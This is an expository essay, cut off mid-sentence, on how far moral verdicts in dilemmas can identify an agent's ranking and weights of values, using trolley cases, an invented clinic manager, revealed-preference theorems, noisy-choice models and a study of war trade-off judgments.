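# When moral choices identify an agent's values, and when they do not

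## What it means for choices to reveal values

When an agent picks one good over another, the choice is evidence of how it ranks the two. In the twentieth century, economists built a theory of consumer behaviour on such evidence and called it revealed preference. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to moral choices. They present dilemmas to people or AI systems, record the answers, and infer how the respondent ranks honesty against loyalty, or saving lives against keeping a rule. The answers reveal more about that ranking when they rule out more alternatives, and a single answer usually rules out few.

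In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, the driver of a runaway trolley will kill five workmen on the track ahead unless he steers onto a spur, where he will kill one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reported that everybody she had asked said it was permissible for him to turn. A verdict is an observed choice or judgment in one dilemma, such as the judgment that the driver may turn.

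At least three rankings of values would lead a driver to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a spur where it will kill one. The driver may care only about the number of deaths. He may hold, with Foot, that killing is worse than letting die, and turn the trolley because he kills somebody on either track and killing five is worse than killing one. Or his first rule may be never to use one person as a means of saving others, with the number of deaths counting only after that. Under Thomson's test, the driver uses the one person only if the rescue would have failed had that person vanished just beforehand. Turning the trolley doesn't break the rule, because the five would be just as safe if the spur were empty.

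Other cases separate these rankings. In one that Thomson discussed, a bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley. In another, a surgeon could cut up one healthy patient to supply organs for five dying ones. A third changes the bystander's case so that the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the one man on that track stops the trolley from reaching them.

| Case | Fewest deaths | Killing is worse than letting die | Never use a person, then fewest deaths | Thomson's verdict |
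| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | turn | turn | turn | may turn |
| Bystander | turn | do not turn | turn | may turn |
| Surgeon | operate | do not operate | do not operate | may not operate |
| Loop | turn | do not turn | do not turn | may turn |

Of Thomson's four verdicts, only the one on the driver's case fits every ranking in the table. Her verdict on the surgeon's case rules out "fewest deaths", her verdict on the bystander's case rules out Foot's principle, and her verdict on the loop case rules out the rule against using people. Someone who shares all four verdicts therefore holds none of these rankings in this simple form.

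### Rankings and weights

A value ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of values, or of options by how well they serve those values. Complete means that, for any two items, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Real agents may lack both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of one friend or of two acquaintances. This need not mean that she considers the two outcomes equal, since she may be unable to compare them. A test that forces her to choose cannot distinguish these cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a procedure that lets language models answer "equal" or "depends" to a dilemma. The ranking leaves out those answers, and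 a separate figure records how often they occur, so a reader who looks only at the ranking will not see the indecision.

Preferences can fail to be transitive when options serve several values at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example in which an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Each preference makes sense by itself, but together they form a circle. The standard objection to such preferences is the money pump. If she will pay ten cents for every swap she likes, a dealer can keep offering her swaps indefinitely and collect ten cents each time. Donald Davidson instead objected that circular preferences conflict with the meaning of "preferred to", just as a circular relation could not be what "longer than" means.

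A utility function can represent a complete and transitive ranking by giving better options higher numbers (some authors call the moral version a rightness function). If only the order matters, the sizes of the numbers carry no information, so (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) describe the same ordinal ranking.

Value weights give more information than a ranking because they imply an exchange rate, the number of units of one good that an agent treats as worth one unit of another. Suppose an agent adds up penalties, 1 for each death and *w* for each person used as a means, and picks the option with the smaller total. In the surgeon's case, the penalty is 5 for refusing and 1 + *w* for operating, so an agent that refuses has a *w* of at least 4. An agent with *w* = 5 and another with *w* = 5,000 both refuse, and both rank using a person as a means as worse than a single death. If the organs would save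 a hundred patients, the agent with *w* = 5 operates while the other still refuses.

Some agents may have no exchange rate at all. A lexicographic preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* define it, gives one good absolute priority, so that no quantity of the other can make up for losing it. Someone who would refuse to operate however many patients were dying has such a preference. Adding penalties also requires the assumption that using a person is equally bad however many lives are at stake. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites work by Cohen and Ahn in which models from the exponential family often fitted people's answers to moral dilemmas best.

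### Fit, uniqueness and prediction

An observer with a set of an agent's verdicts can ask whether any ordering fits them (rationalizability), whether only one does (identification), and whether the fitted ordering predicts the agent's next verdict (generalization). A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the others.

Verdicts are rationalizable when at least one ordering or utility function in a specified class would produce them. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, count a preference as rationalizing a set of choices if it ranks every chosen option at least as high as the option the subject passed over. They point out that complete indifference then rationalizes any behaviour. The observer therefore has to restrict the class of preferences before a good fit is informative.

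If the observer allows only strict orderings, without ties, an agent's verdicts may not fit any ordering. An agent that puts honesty above loyalty, loyalty above mercy, and mercy above honesty does not contradict itself on any single pair, but no strict ordering fits all three verdicts. Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, call the absence of direct reversals "local consistency" and distinguish it from the global coherence that a single ordering requires. Economists have axioms that exclude such cycles, including the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which tests choices from varying sets of options.

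Identification asks for more. An ordering is identified when it is the only one, within the class considered, that fits. Keep the three values, and let the agent give two verdicts: honesty over loyalty, and honesty over mercy. Two strict orderings fit:

- honesty, loyalty, mercy
- honesty, mercy, loyalty

The verdicts are rationalizable, but they only partially identify the ordering, because they leave two of the six possible strict orderings. One more verdict, on loyalty against mercy, would fully identify it.

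More data do not always help. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) illustrate the harder case with a quantity whose average equals the difference between two unknown numbers, μ₁ − μ₂. A large enough sample gives the difference as precisely as needed. But if the difference is −4, the pair could be 2 and 6, 10 and 14, or infinitely many others, and a larger sample would not narrow them down. Choosing among them requires outside information. For example, if we assume that μ₂ is three times μ₁, the numbers must be 2 and 6. An observer who does not know how rational an agent is faces this harder problem, because even a full record of the agent's behaviour leaves open how much of it to attribute to values and how much to error.

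Chambers and colleagues show that choices can identify an agent's preferences if the class of possible preferences meets certain conditions. The main condition, local strictness, requires that whenever one option is at least as good as another, there are options very close to each of them between which the agent has a strict preference. This excludes complete indifference. Together with some technical conditions, local strictness guarantees that every preference that fits the data converges on the agent's true one as a suitable series of paired choices grows without limit. The theorem suits lotteries or bundles of goods, which an experimenter can vary in small steps. Dilemmas told as stories can seldom be varied so finely, and a test contains a limited number of them.

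Generalization means predicting verdicts not yet seen. The economists Bernheim and Rangel, quoted in Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), describe an analyst who chooses a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, estimates the parameters from recorded choices, and then works out which option the estimated function ranks highest in situations nobody has observed. A function that fits the recorded choices well may still predict new ones poorly. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, note that rationalizing past choices is easier than learning a function that predicts future ones. According to *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014), an analyst who accepts any utility function that rises with quantity at a diminishing rate will not get reliable forecasts and needs to commit to a narrower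 class. A very flexible theory can also overfit, matching the known verdicts so closely, errors included, that it predicts new ones worse.

An observer can predict some of an agent's choices without identifying how the agent orders values. The two verdicts on honesty leave two possible orderings, and both rank honesty above loyalty and mercy, so the observer can predict that honesty will win any further contest with either. The orderings differ only on loyalty against mercy, so the observer has no basis for predicting that choice. An observer can also identify an ordering from this month's verdicts and mispredict next month's. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* reports that many participants' utility functions shifted from session to session. It distinguishes people's values, which earlier work found generally stable, from the way they apply those values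 to particular actions, which is less stable. Thomson later withdrew her own verdict on the bystander.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

An agent's choices may fit more than one ordering, and how much that should trouble an observer depends on what an ordering is supposed to be. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". On this view, an ordering is a compact description of an agent's choices and implies nothing about what goes on inside the agent. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the view has modern defenders such as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who held in 2008 that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent.

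Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the rival view that preferences are real states of the agent that help produce its choices. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Beck gives two further arguments against the behaviourist reading. First, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream, anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will mispredict Sam's next meal. Second, preferences could not explain choices if they were just patterns of choice. "She chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" would mean only "she chose it because she chose it".

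The wasabi problem also arises in moral dilemmas. In the trolley case, a respondent who declines to throw the switch may care about not killing, or may doubt that the switch would work. Dilemmas add another difficulty, because hardly anyone who judges the trolley case will ever face it. The chapter *Principle of Revealed Preference* classes attitudes to hypothetical situations, such as what one would do as emperor of Rome, as mental preferences, which it defines without reference to actual choice. A strict behaviourist can still count the respondent's answer as verbal behaviour, and so as another choice to summarize, while a mentalist can take it as a report on the respondent's own mind.

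When an agent's verdicts fit more than one account of its values, the difference sometimes matters to behaviourists and mentalists alike. The two orderings that fit the honesty verdicts disagree about a choice the agent could still make, so even a pure summary of its choices is incomplete until someone observes that choice. Behaviourists and mentalists disagree about observationally equivalent accounts, which predict the same verdicts in every case that could be observed. For a behaviourist, such accounts differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and the analyst may use whichever is more convenient. For a mentalist, one account may describe the state that produces the verdicts while the other describes nothing in the agent, and no further verdict will show which is which.

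The difference between describing an agent's choices and explaining them matters in practice, even when two agents' choices match only in the cases tested. Suppose two surgeons refuse to cut up a healthy patient for his organs, one out of regard for him and the other from fear of prosecution. As long as every dilemma on the test assumes a working legal system, they make the same choices, and the same ranking of options describes both equally well. To predict what each would do if prosecution were no longer a threat, an observer needs to know why each refused.

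Dietrich and List accept that some non-uniqueness is harmless even to a mentalist. The utility functions that economists infer from choices between lotteries are unique only up to a change of zero point and unit, which doesn't matter until somebody uses the numbers to compare one person's well-being with another's. Robert Nozick raised a more radical doubt when he wrote that the process of deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". If he was right, an agent may have no settled weights before it faces a dilemma, in which case its earlier verdicts could not identify any.

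### Who needs an answer

Economists mostly want forecasts, so they can accept many utility functions as long as all of them predict the same next purchase. Moral psychologists want to know which considerations influence a judgment. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites experiments by Gawronski and colleagues in which sensitivity to consequences and to moral norms both helped explain why people answered dilemmas differently, and it adds that a person may hold a value and fail to bring it to mind in a given case. Moral philosophers such as Thomson look for the principle that justifies a verdict. It matters to them whether only one principle fits the verdicts, because two principles can agree on every case discussed so far and still offer different justifications.

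People who study or build AI systems have adopted the same methods. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) had language models choose between actions that served competing values and ranked the values by how often they won. It compared these revealed rankings with stated ones for two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found a slightly negative correlation. Privacy ranked fourteenth in both models' stated values but first in their choices. A developer who wants to specify a system's values, rather than measure them, starts with a set of approved verdicts and hopes the system will extend them correctly. An acceptable ordering of values that fits those verdicts is not enough, because the system may have learned a different ordering that fits them just as well.

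## How many verdicts fix a ranking, and how many fix weights

Mara, an invented clinic manager, cares about honesty, loyalty, care, fairness and freedom, in that order. An observer wants to learn this ranking and, if possible, how much weight she gives each value, by asking her to judge dilemmas in which two of the values conflict. Suppose for now that she makes no mistakes and never treats two values as equal.

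### Counting verdicts for a ranking

Five values have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 strict rankings. If Mara puts honesty above loyalty, 60 remain. How quickly further verdicts narrow these down depends on which pairs she judges. If she also puts honesty above care, fairness and freedom, she has given four verdicts and 24 rankings still fit, because she hasn't compared the other four values with each other. If her four verdicts had instead put honesty above loyalty, loyalty above care, care above fairness, and fairness above freedom, only one ranking would fit.

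That set works because it covers every pair of neighbours in her ranking, and transitivity then settles the other six pairs. Each pair of neighbours is also necessary. If Mara had never judged care against fairness, which are neighbours, swapping them would change the order of no other pair, since no value lies between them. The altered ranking would then fit all her verdicts as well as the true one does. Pairwise verdicts therefore identify a strict ranking exactly when they include every pair of neighbours in it, which takes at least four verdicts for five values.

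The observer can't aim for those four without already knowing the ranking. Six verdicts won't always do, because six two-way answers have only 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, too few to tell 120 rankings apart. Seven answers have 128 patterns, and seven verdicts are always enough if the observer chooses each question in the light of earlier answers:

1. Mara compares two of the values, then two others, then the winners of those two contests. These three verdicts give a chain of three values, plus a fourth value that she ranks somewhere below the top of the chain.
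2. She compares the fifth value with the middle of the chain, and then with the top or the bottom. Two verdicts place it.
3. The leftover value from the first step has at most three possible rivals below the top of the chain. She compares it with the middle one and then, if necessary, with one of the others, so two more verdicts place it.

An observer who writes the questionnaire in advance must ask about all ten pairs of the five values, since the two values in any omitted pair might be adjacent in the ranking. With ten values, fixing the ranking takes 9 verdicts at best, at least 22 in the worst case, and 45 if all the questions are set in advance.

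The longer questionnaire, however, has the advantage that answers free of cycles are some evidence that the respondent has a ranking. Ten two-way answers have 1,024 possible patterns, and only 120 of them are free of cycles, so somebody who answered by tossing a coin would produce a ranking about 12% of the time. The seven-verdict procedure gives no such evidence, because it asks only questions that the earlier answers leave open and therefore produces a ranking even if the respondent tosses a coin throughout.

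### Why strict verdicts never fix the weights

A ranking of single values is not enough to predict what Mara will do when one option serves two values at once, or one value several times. The observer also needs weights. For her top three values, let a unit of honesty be one lie avoided, a unit of loyalty one promise kept to a colleague, and a unit of care one patient comforted. An option is then a list of three amounts, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃). If Mara has weights w = (w₁, w₂, w₃), she scores each option by w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and picks the one with the higher score. Her verdict for x over y means that w·(x − y) > 0.

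A verdict favoring honesty over loyalty, for example, has the difference vector (1, −1, 0) and implies only that w₁ is greater than w₂. The table compares two sets of weights that agree on three verdicts and disagree on a fourth.

| Dilemma | Scores with weights (5, 4, 3) | Scores with weights (5, 4, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a lie, or keep a promise | 5 to 4: avoid the lie | 5 to 4: avoid the lie |
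| Keep a promise, or comfort a patient | 4 to 3: keep the promise | 4 to 2: keep the promise |
| Keep a promise and comfort a patient, or avoid a lie | 7 to 5: promise and patient | 6 to 5: promise and patient |
| Comfort two patients, or avoid a lie | 6 to 5: comfort the patients | 4 to 5: avoid the lie |

The first three verdicts leave far more than two candidates. Since only the ratios of the weights matter, the observer can set honesty at 5. The possible weights for loyalty and care then fill a triangle with corners at (5, 5), (5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5). If loyalty weighs 4, care can weigh anything between 1 and 4. The question about two patients divides the triangle along the line where care weighs 2.5, and either answer rules out half of its area.

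Further questions shrink the region, but they cannot reduce it to a point. Suppose some weights w fit a finite list of strict verdicts. Each verdict holds by some margin, so any change to w that is small enough to use up less than the smallest margin, in any direction, preserves every verdict. Multiplying w by a positive number does too. The weights that fit therefore form an open cone, a set of rays from the origin that does not include its boundary. With two or more values, a non-empty open cone contains more than one ray, and so more than one exchange rate.

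Peter Fishburn noted in *Additive measurement* that when additive utilities exist on a finite set, they are "not generally unique in any simple sense". The simple uniqueness theorems mostly concern infinite sets of options, where amounts can vary without gaps.

Verdicts of indifference are much more informative because each one gives an equation, w·(x − y) = 0. Suppose Mara is indifferent between avoiding four lies and keeping five promises, and between keeping three promises and comforting four patients. Then 4w₁ = 5w₂ and 3w₂ = 4w₃, so her weights are proportional to (5, 4, 3). The equations also allow (−5, −4, −3), the weights of somebody who likes lies. One strict verdict, such as preferring one avoided lie to nothing, rules that out. In general, *d* − 1 independent indifference verdicts and one strict verdict fix *d* weights up to scale. Independent means that no equation follows from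 the others. For example, indifference between avoiding eight lies and keeping ten promises would only repeat 4w₁ = 5w₂. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* connects uniqueness with linearly independent equations like these, and Fishburn and Roberts, in *Uniqueness in Finite Measurement*, survey the sets of numbers that such systems can single out.

For Mara's five values, then, four indifference verdicts and one strict verdict would be enough. But indifference verdicts are hard to find. A forced choice gives respondents no way to report indifference, and a respondent who says "about equal" may have a range of exchange rates in mind. An observer who raises and lowers the number of promises until Mara changes her mind learns only that the exchange rate lies between two tested ratios.

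*Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) describes a theorem by Sertel and Slinko that shows how wide the remaining gap can be. The theorem concerns bundles of a fixed size made from three kinds of item. Suppose Mara strictly ranks all 28 bundles of six, such as two lies avoided, three promises kept and one patient comforted. Her ranking gives a verdict on each of 378 pairs. Because all the bundles are the same size, adding a constant to all three weights changes no verdict, so the observer can set honesty at 1 and care at 0. The ranking then places loyalty's weight between two neighbouring fractions with denominators of at most six. If the true weight is 0.71, those fractions are 2/3 and 3/4. Bundles of twelve give 4,095 pairs and narrow the gap to between 7/10 and 5/7. People's judgments about war, which the next section examines, bound an exchange rate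 in a similar way.

### Absolute priority or a heavy weight

Suppose Mara gives honesty absolute priority and will not tell a lie, however many promises it would let her keep. No pair of weights fully describes this rule, but weights can match its verdicts on a limited test. If no dilemma sets more than ten promises against each lie, weights of 11 for honesty and 1 for loyalty give the same verdicts as absolute priority, because avoiding one lie scores 11 and keeping ten promises scores only 10. When both options involve the same number of lies, both rules decide by counting promises. The verdicts differ only outside the test, where the weights give a tie at eleven promises per lie and favor lying at twelve.

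Weights can reproduce a strict order of priority among all five values, but they grow quickly. If no option contains more than ten units of any value, weights of 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 reproduce that order.

Linguists have argued over the same problem. In Optimality Theory, a grammar ranks its constraints and gives each one absolute priority over those below it. Prince (2007) shows in *Let the decimal system do it for you* that for three constraints with at most two violations each, weights of 9, 3 and 1 give the same verdicts as the ranking. He accepts that weights can match any finite collection of data, but objects that languages set no upper limit on violations, so a cap chosen for convenience explains nothing about the language.

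Whether that objection applies to Mara depends on which dilemmas she could face. In a clinic where no more than ten promises are ever at stake, the two accounts of her values differ only about situations that will not arise. For somebody whose decisions affect millions of people, they differ about ordinary cases. A single verdict for keeping twelve promises over avoiding one lie would refute absolute priority, but no finite number of refusals can establish it, because a large enough finite weight on avoiding lies would always fit them too.

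Prince also constructs a utility function for absolute priority, provided violations come in whole numbers. Prince writes a 1 for each violation of the top rule, then a 0, then a 1 for each violation of the next rule and another 0, and puts a decimal point in front. For Mara, no lies and two broken promises become 0.0110, while one lie and no broken promises become 0.100. Smaller numbers are better, and however many promises Mara breaks, the first figure stays below 0.1. An agent can therefore have a utility function without an exchange rate. Each further violation of a rule adds less to the total than the one before, which a weighted sum does not allow.

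### When no weights fit

Suppose Mara puts honesty above loyalty, but puts loyalty with care above honesty with care. She would rather avoid a lie than keep a promise, yet when both options also comfort a patient, she would rather keep the promise. There is no cycle here. A complete and transitive ranking fits both verdicts:

- loyalty with care
- honesty with care
- honesty
- loyalty

However, no weights fit both verdicts. The first requires w₁ > w₂. The second requires w₂ > w₁, because care adds w₃ to both sides and the w₃ terms cancel. The two difference vectors, (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), sum to zero.

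Gordan's theorem, a result about systems of inequalities, turns this into a general test. Some weights fit a finite list of strict verdicts if and only if no combination of their difference vectors, with coefficients that are non-negative and not all zero, sums to zero. To prove the "only if" direction, suppose w fits. Then w·v is positive for every difference vector v, so any such combination also has a positive product with w and cannot be zero.

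For the other half, the weighted averages of the difference vectors form a solid shape with flat sides. If no combination sums to zero, the shape does not contain the origin, so it has a nonzero point p nearest the origin. Moving from p towards any difference vector v cannot get closer to the origin, so p·v is at least as large as p·p, which is positive. The coordinates of p are therefore weights that fit every verdict. To ensure that every weight is positive, it is enough to add verdicts that one unit of each value is better than none.

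The test fails when the observer can pick some of Mara's verdicts, repeating them if necessary, so that the chosen options and the rejected options contain the same total amount of every value. For example, Mara breaks a promise to avoid a lie in one situation and lies to keep a promise in another, and regards both as improvements although the totals have not changed. Slinko describes a parallel case in which an agent accepts each bet in a portfolio because it looks favourable, yet the gains and losses cancel exactly. Unlike the money pump, this needs no circular preferences.

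A partial remedy is to require that adding the same value to both options never reverse a verdict. Slinko calls this condition de Finetti's axiom. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved in 1959 that when an agent ranks all the combinations of up to four items, the axiom guarantees that some set of weights fits the ranking. Fishburn explains in *Cancellation Conditions* that this guarantee fails for five or more items. Slinko gives a complete ranking of the combinations of five items that obeys the axiom, yet no weights fit it. Four verdicts from that ranking are enough to show why, with Mara's values in place of his numbered items.

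| Chosen | Rejected |
| --- | --- |
| loyalty | care, freedom |
| fairness, care | loyalty, freedom |
| honesty, freedom | care, loyalty |
| freedom, care, loyalty | fairness, honesty |

Each column contains loyalty, care and freedom twice, and honesty and fairness once. The four difference vectors therefore sum to zero, so no weights can fit all four verdicts, although no single verdict or pair of verdicts looks odd. If no weights fit a complete ranking of the combinations of *n* items, some set of at most *n* + 1 distinct verdicts is enough to show it.

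Mara can fail the test and still be rational. She may think that loyalty matters more when somebody is also receiving care. The two values then interact, so adding their separate weights describes her badly. The observer can allow for this by giving "loyalty and care together" a weight of its own. In the example with honesty and loyalty, weights of 2, 1 and 1 for the three values and 2 for the combination fit both verdicts. But each added term makes the theory harder to refute, which becomes a serious problem when philosophers fit principles to trolley cases.

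### What inconsistent answers reveal

Real respondents sometimes give different answers to the same dilemma, and only some of these errors show up in the data. Suppose Mara judges all ten pairs of values and errs once, by putting care above honesty. Her verdicts now contain a cycle through honesty, loyalty and care, and reversing any one of those three verdicts removes it. Three different rankings therefore fit her answers equally well, each matching nine of the ten. If she instead errs by putting loyalty above honesty, which are adjacent in her ranking, her answers still form a consistent ranking, but with those two values in the wrong order. This second error is also more likely if people err most often when values are close.

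Asking repeatedly helps, and it can reveal more than the ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which in this setting is the same as economists' logit model. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing x over y (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of x to the chance of y) equal β w·(x − y). Here β is the noise scale, and a larger β means fewer slips.

When β is 1, Mara chooses a promise over a patient 73% of the time with weights of (5, 4, 3) and 88% of the time with weights of (5, 4, 2). Without errors, she would give the same verdict on this pair under both sets of weights, so her errors provide information about the weights that perfectly consistent choices would not. From a hundred independent repetitions, an observer could estimate log-odds of 1 to within about 0.44 either way, which is enough to tell them from log-odds of 2. But independent repetitions may be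 hard to get from one person, since she may remember her earlier answers. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that if an observer pools many people's answers instead, the estimated score depends on how the method combines their disagreements.

The choice of dilemmas also matters. Comparing one unit of one value with one unit of another reveals only differences between weights. Weights of (5, 4, 3) and (105, 104, 103) on honesty, loyalty and care therefore predict identical frequencies, even though avoiding a lie matters five-thirds as much as a patient's comfort under the first set and nearly the same under the second. To separate them, the difference vectors have to span the whole space, meaning that some combination of them can produce any list of amounts. With three values, it is enough to add a dilemma that sets a promise and a patient's comfort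 together against a lie. If the log-odds are 1 for honesty over loyalty, 1 for loyalty over care, and 2 for loyalty with care over honesty, the only solution is βw = (5, 4, 3).

The observer still cannot separate the weights from the noise scale. An agent with weights of (10, 8, 6) and β = ½ errs as often as one with (5, 4, 3) and β = 1. This does not affect the exchange rates, because β cancels when one weight is divided by another, but they depend on the assumed shape of the noise. If Mara chooses honesty over loyalty 73.1% of the time and honesty over care 95.3% of the time, the second difference in weight is 3 times the first under the logit model and about 2.7 times under a model with normally distributed noise.

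Comparisons can leave even more undetermined when each one stays within a single context. Rawat gives the example of an engine that its owner can keep or replace at low or high mileage. The true score for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, while the score for replacing it is −0.5 at both. A standard method that learns from comparisons within each mileage correctly recovers the difference between keeping and replacing in both cases. But with no comparisons between mileages to correct it, the method scores keeping at 0.24 for low mileage and 0.30 for high, which reverses the true order. Similarly, an observer who saw only verdicts within hospital dilemmas and verdicts within school dilemmas could not tell whether Mara thinks the best hospital outcome is better than the best school outcome.

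Other kinds of question can supply information that comparisons do not. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. In the paper's setup, each answer has its own average score and its own amount of noise. Comparisons alone then cannot determine the zero point or the unit of the scores, because adding a constant to all the averages, or multiplying the averages and noise by the same positive number, leaves every choice probability unchanged.

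Fang and colleagues solve this by also asking, about each answer on its own, whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold and whether it exceeds a higher one. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4, and an answer exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If its quality follows a normal curve, its average is 4 and its standard deviation is 2. Two such percentages always determine the average and standard deviation, provided that the thresholds mean the same thing for every answer. In their experiments, they took these threshold labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale came from a second source of judgment and not from the original comparisons.

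Mara might also refuse to rank two options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let respondents answer "incomparable" as well as "equal", and infer a separate utility for each objective. The extra answer shows where objectives conflict, but it brings a new ambiguity, because the answers alone cannot show which inferred objective is honesty. The model computes every probability from the sum and spread of the two options' utility differences across objectives, and neither changes if two objectives are swapped.

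### What unlimited data would settle

Any finite list of strict verdicts leaves a cone of possible weights, but the cone can narrow towards a single ray as the list grows. For this to happen, the convergence theorem by Chambers and colleagues requires local strictness, and the tested options must come arbitrarily close to every possible option. Every pair of tested options must also appear eventually, and the class of candidate preferences must be closed, meaning that no sequence of candidates converges to a preference outside it.

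In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, Bob prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the experimenter can test any number except 0. A rival account says that 0 is as good as 1, and that utility drops steeply just above 0 and then rises steadily. This account fits all of Bob's choices as long as the drop ends before the smallest number tested. If the experimenter tests smaller numbers, a rival with a steeper drop fits those choices too. The experimenter therefore never learns where 0 belongs in Bob's ranking, however close to 0 the tested numbers get.

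Linear weights avoid this problem if the options are lotteries. Suppose Mara chooses between keeping a promise for certain and a lottery that avoids a lie with probability *q* and otherwise comforts a patient. With weights of (5, 4, 3) she switches to the lottery once *q* passes one-half, and with (5, 4, 2) once it passes two-thirds. By varying *q* in smaller and smaller steps, an observer can locate her switching point to any desired precision. Lotteries that always deliver exactly one of the three goods still can't distinguish (5, 4, 3) from (105, 104, 103). Adding "nothing happens" as a fourth prize, with a weight of zero, lets the observer tell them apart.

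Chambers and colleagues also prove a version for noisy choices. Their estimate is the preference that contradicts the fewest observed choices. The result assumes very little about the noise, requiring only that the agent be more likely to follow her preference than to go against it. The experimenter must also draw the options at random in a way that almost never produces exact indifference. With such weak assumptions, the result guarantees little about how quickly the estimate improves. For lotteries over five prizes, even if the chance of a correct choice stays clearly above one-half, halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on the sample size by 2³², or about four billion. The bound covers the worst case, so an actual experiment may need far fewer choices.

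*Recovering utility* (2023) extends convergence from preferences to the utility numbers behind them, for choices among monetary lotteries whose outcomes depend on uncertain events. Its theorem assumes that a true preference generated the choices. Without that assumption, the earlier theorem by Chambers and colleagues shows that if some preference in the permitted class fits the choices at every stage, however the agent made them, then exactly one preference in that class fits them all.

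Mara's clinic dilemmas involve whole numbers of lies, promises and patients. If those numbers are capped, there are only finitely many different dilemmas. For an observer who sees only strict, error-free verdicts, a range of weights will still fit after Mara has judged every one.

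## The war dilemma: human verdicts that pass a consistency test

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 American adults to trade civilians' lives against soldiers' lives, and tested whether each person's answers could come from a single ranking of outcomes. In the story, country A is certain to win its war against country B, whose rulers started it. If A fights on with conventional weapons, millions of soldiers will die, half from each side, but almost no civilians. If A bombs B's cities, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. A can also combine the two.

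Each respondent judged 21 scenarios. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 million to 7 million, and each civilian killed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Respondents chose the option that felt morally right from a list of two to seven combinations of civilian and soldier deaths, rounded to the nearest million. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, killing no civilians or saving every soldier, and the other fifteen also offered compromises.

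Everyone answered all 21 scenarios twice, each time with a different description, or frame, of the people at risk. In the baseline frame, B's civilians had opposed the war and both armies had drafted their soldiers. The second frame was one of two variants, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

### A contradiction between two verdicts

Guzmán and colleagues describe each outcome by two numbers, the civilians spared (c) and the soldiers saved (s), both in millions. In one scenario, sparing a civilian costs 2 soldiers, so s = 6 − 2c. In another it costs only 1.25, so s = 5 − 1.25c. After rounding, the options are:

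| Soldiers lost per civilian spared | Options (civilians spared, soldiers saved) |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
| 1.25 | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3), (0, 5) |

Suppose a respondent spares all 3 million civilians in the first scenario and sacrifices all 4 million in the second. She protects civilians when it is expensive and gives them up when it is cheap. Neither of her chosen outcomes appears on the other list, but her verdicts still contradict each other if saving more lives of one kind, at no cost to the other, is always better:

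1. She chose (3, 0) when she could have had (0, 6), so (3, 0) is at least as right as (0, 6).
2. (0, 6) is better than (0, 5), because it saves another million soldiers. So (3, 0) is better than (0, 5).
3. She chose (0, 5) when she could have had (3, 1), so (0, 5) is at least as right as (3, 1).
4. (3, 1) is better than (3, 0). So (0, 5) is better than (3, 0), which contradicts step 2.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids contradictions of this kind. Economists state it for a shopper with a budget, but here the budget is the number of soldiers at risk, and the price of sparing a civilian is the number of soldiers given up to do so. A chosen outcome x is directly revealed preferred to y if y was also within the agent's budget, and strictly so if y would have left part of the budget unspent. In the first scenario, (0, 5) would have used 5 of the 6 million. In the second,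 (3, 0) would have used 3.75 of the 5 million. Under GARP, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, then y must not be strictly and directly revealed preferred to x.

The chains can run through many scenarios, so one careless answer can create several contradictions. Guzmán and colleagues count each contradictory pair as a violation, including when an outcome comes out better than itself. In one of their examples, a cycle of five outcomes produces 15 violations. The maximum over the 21 scenarios is 152.

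### From consistent verdicts to a utility function

Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, connects the absence of such contradictions with the existence of a utility function. For a finite set of choices from budget lines, as *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) presents it, three statements are equivalent:

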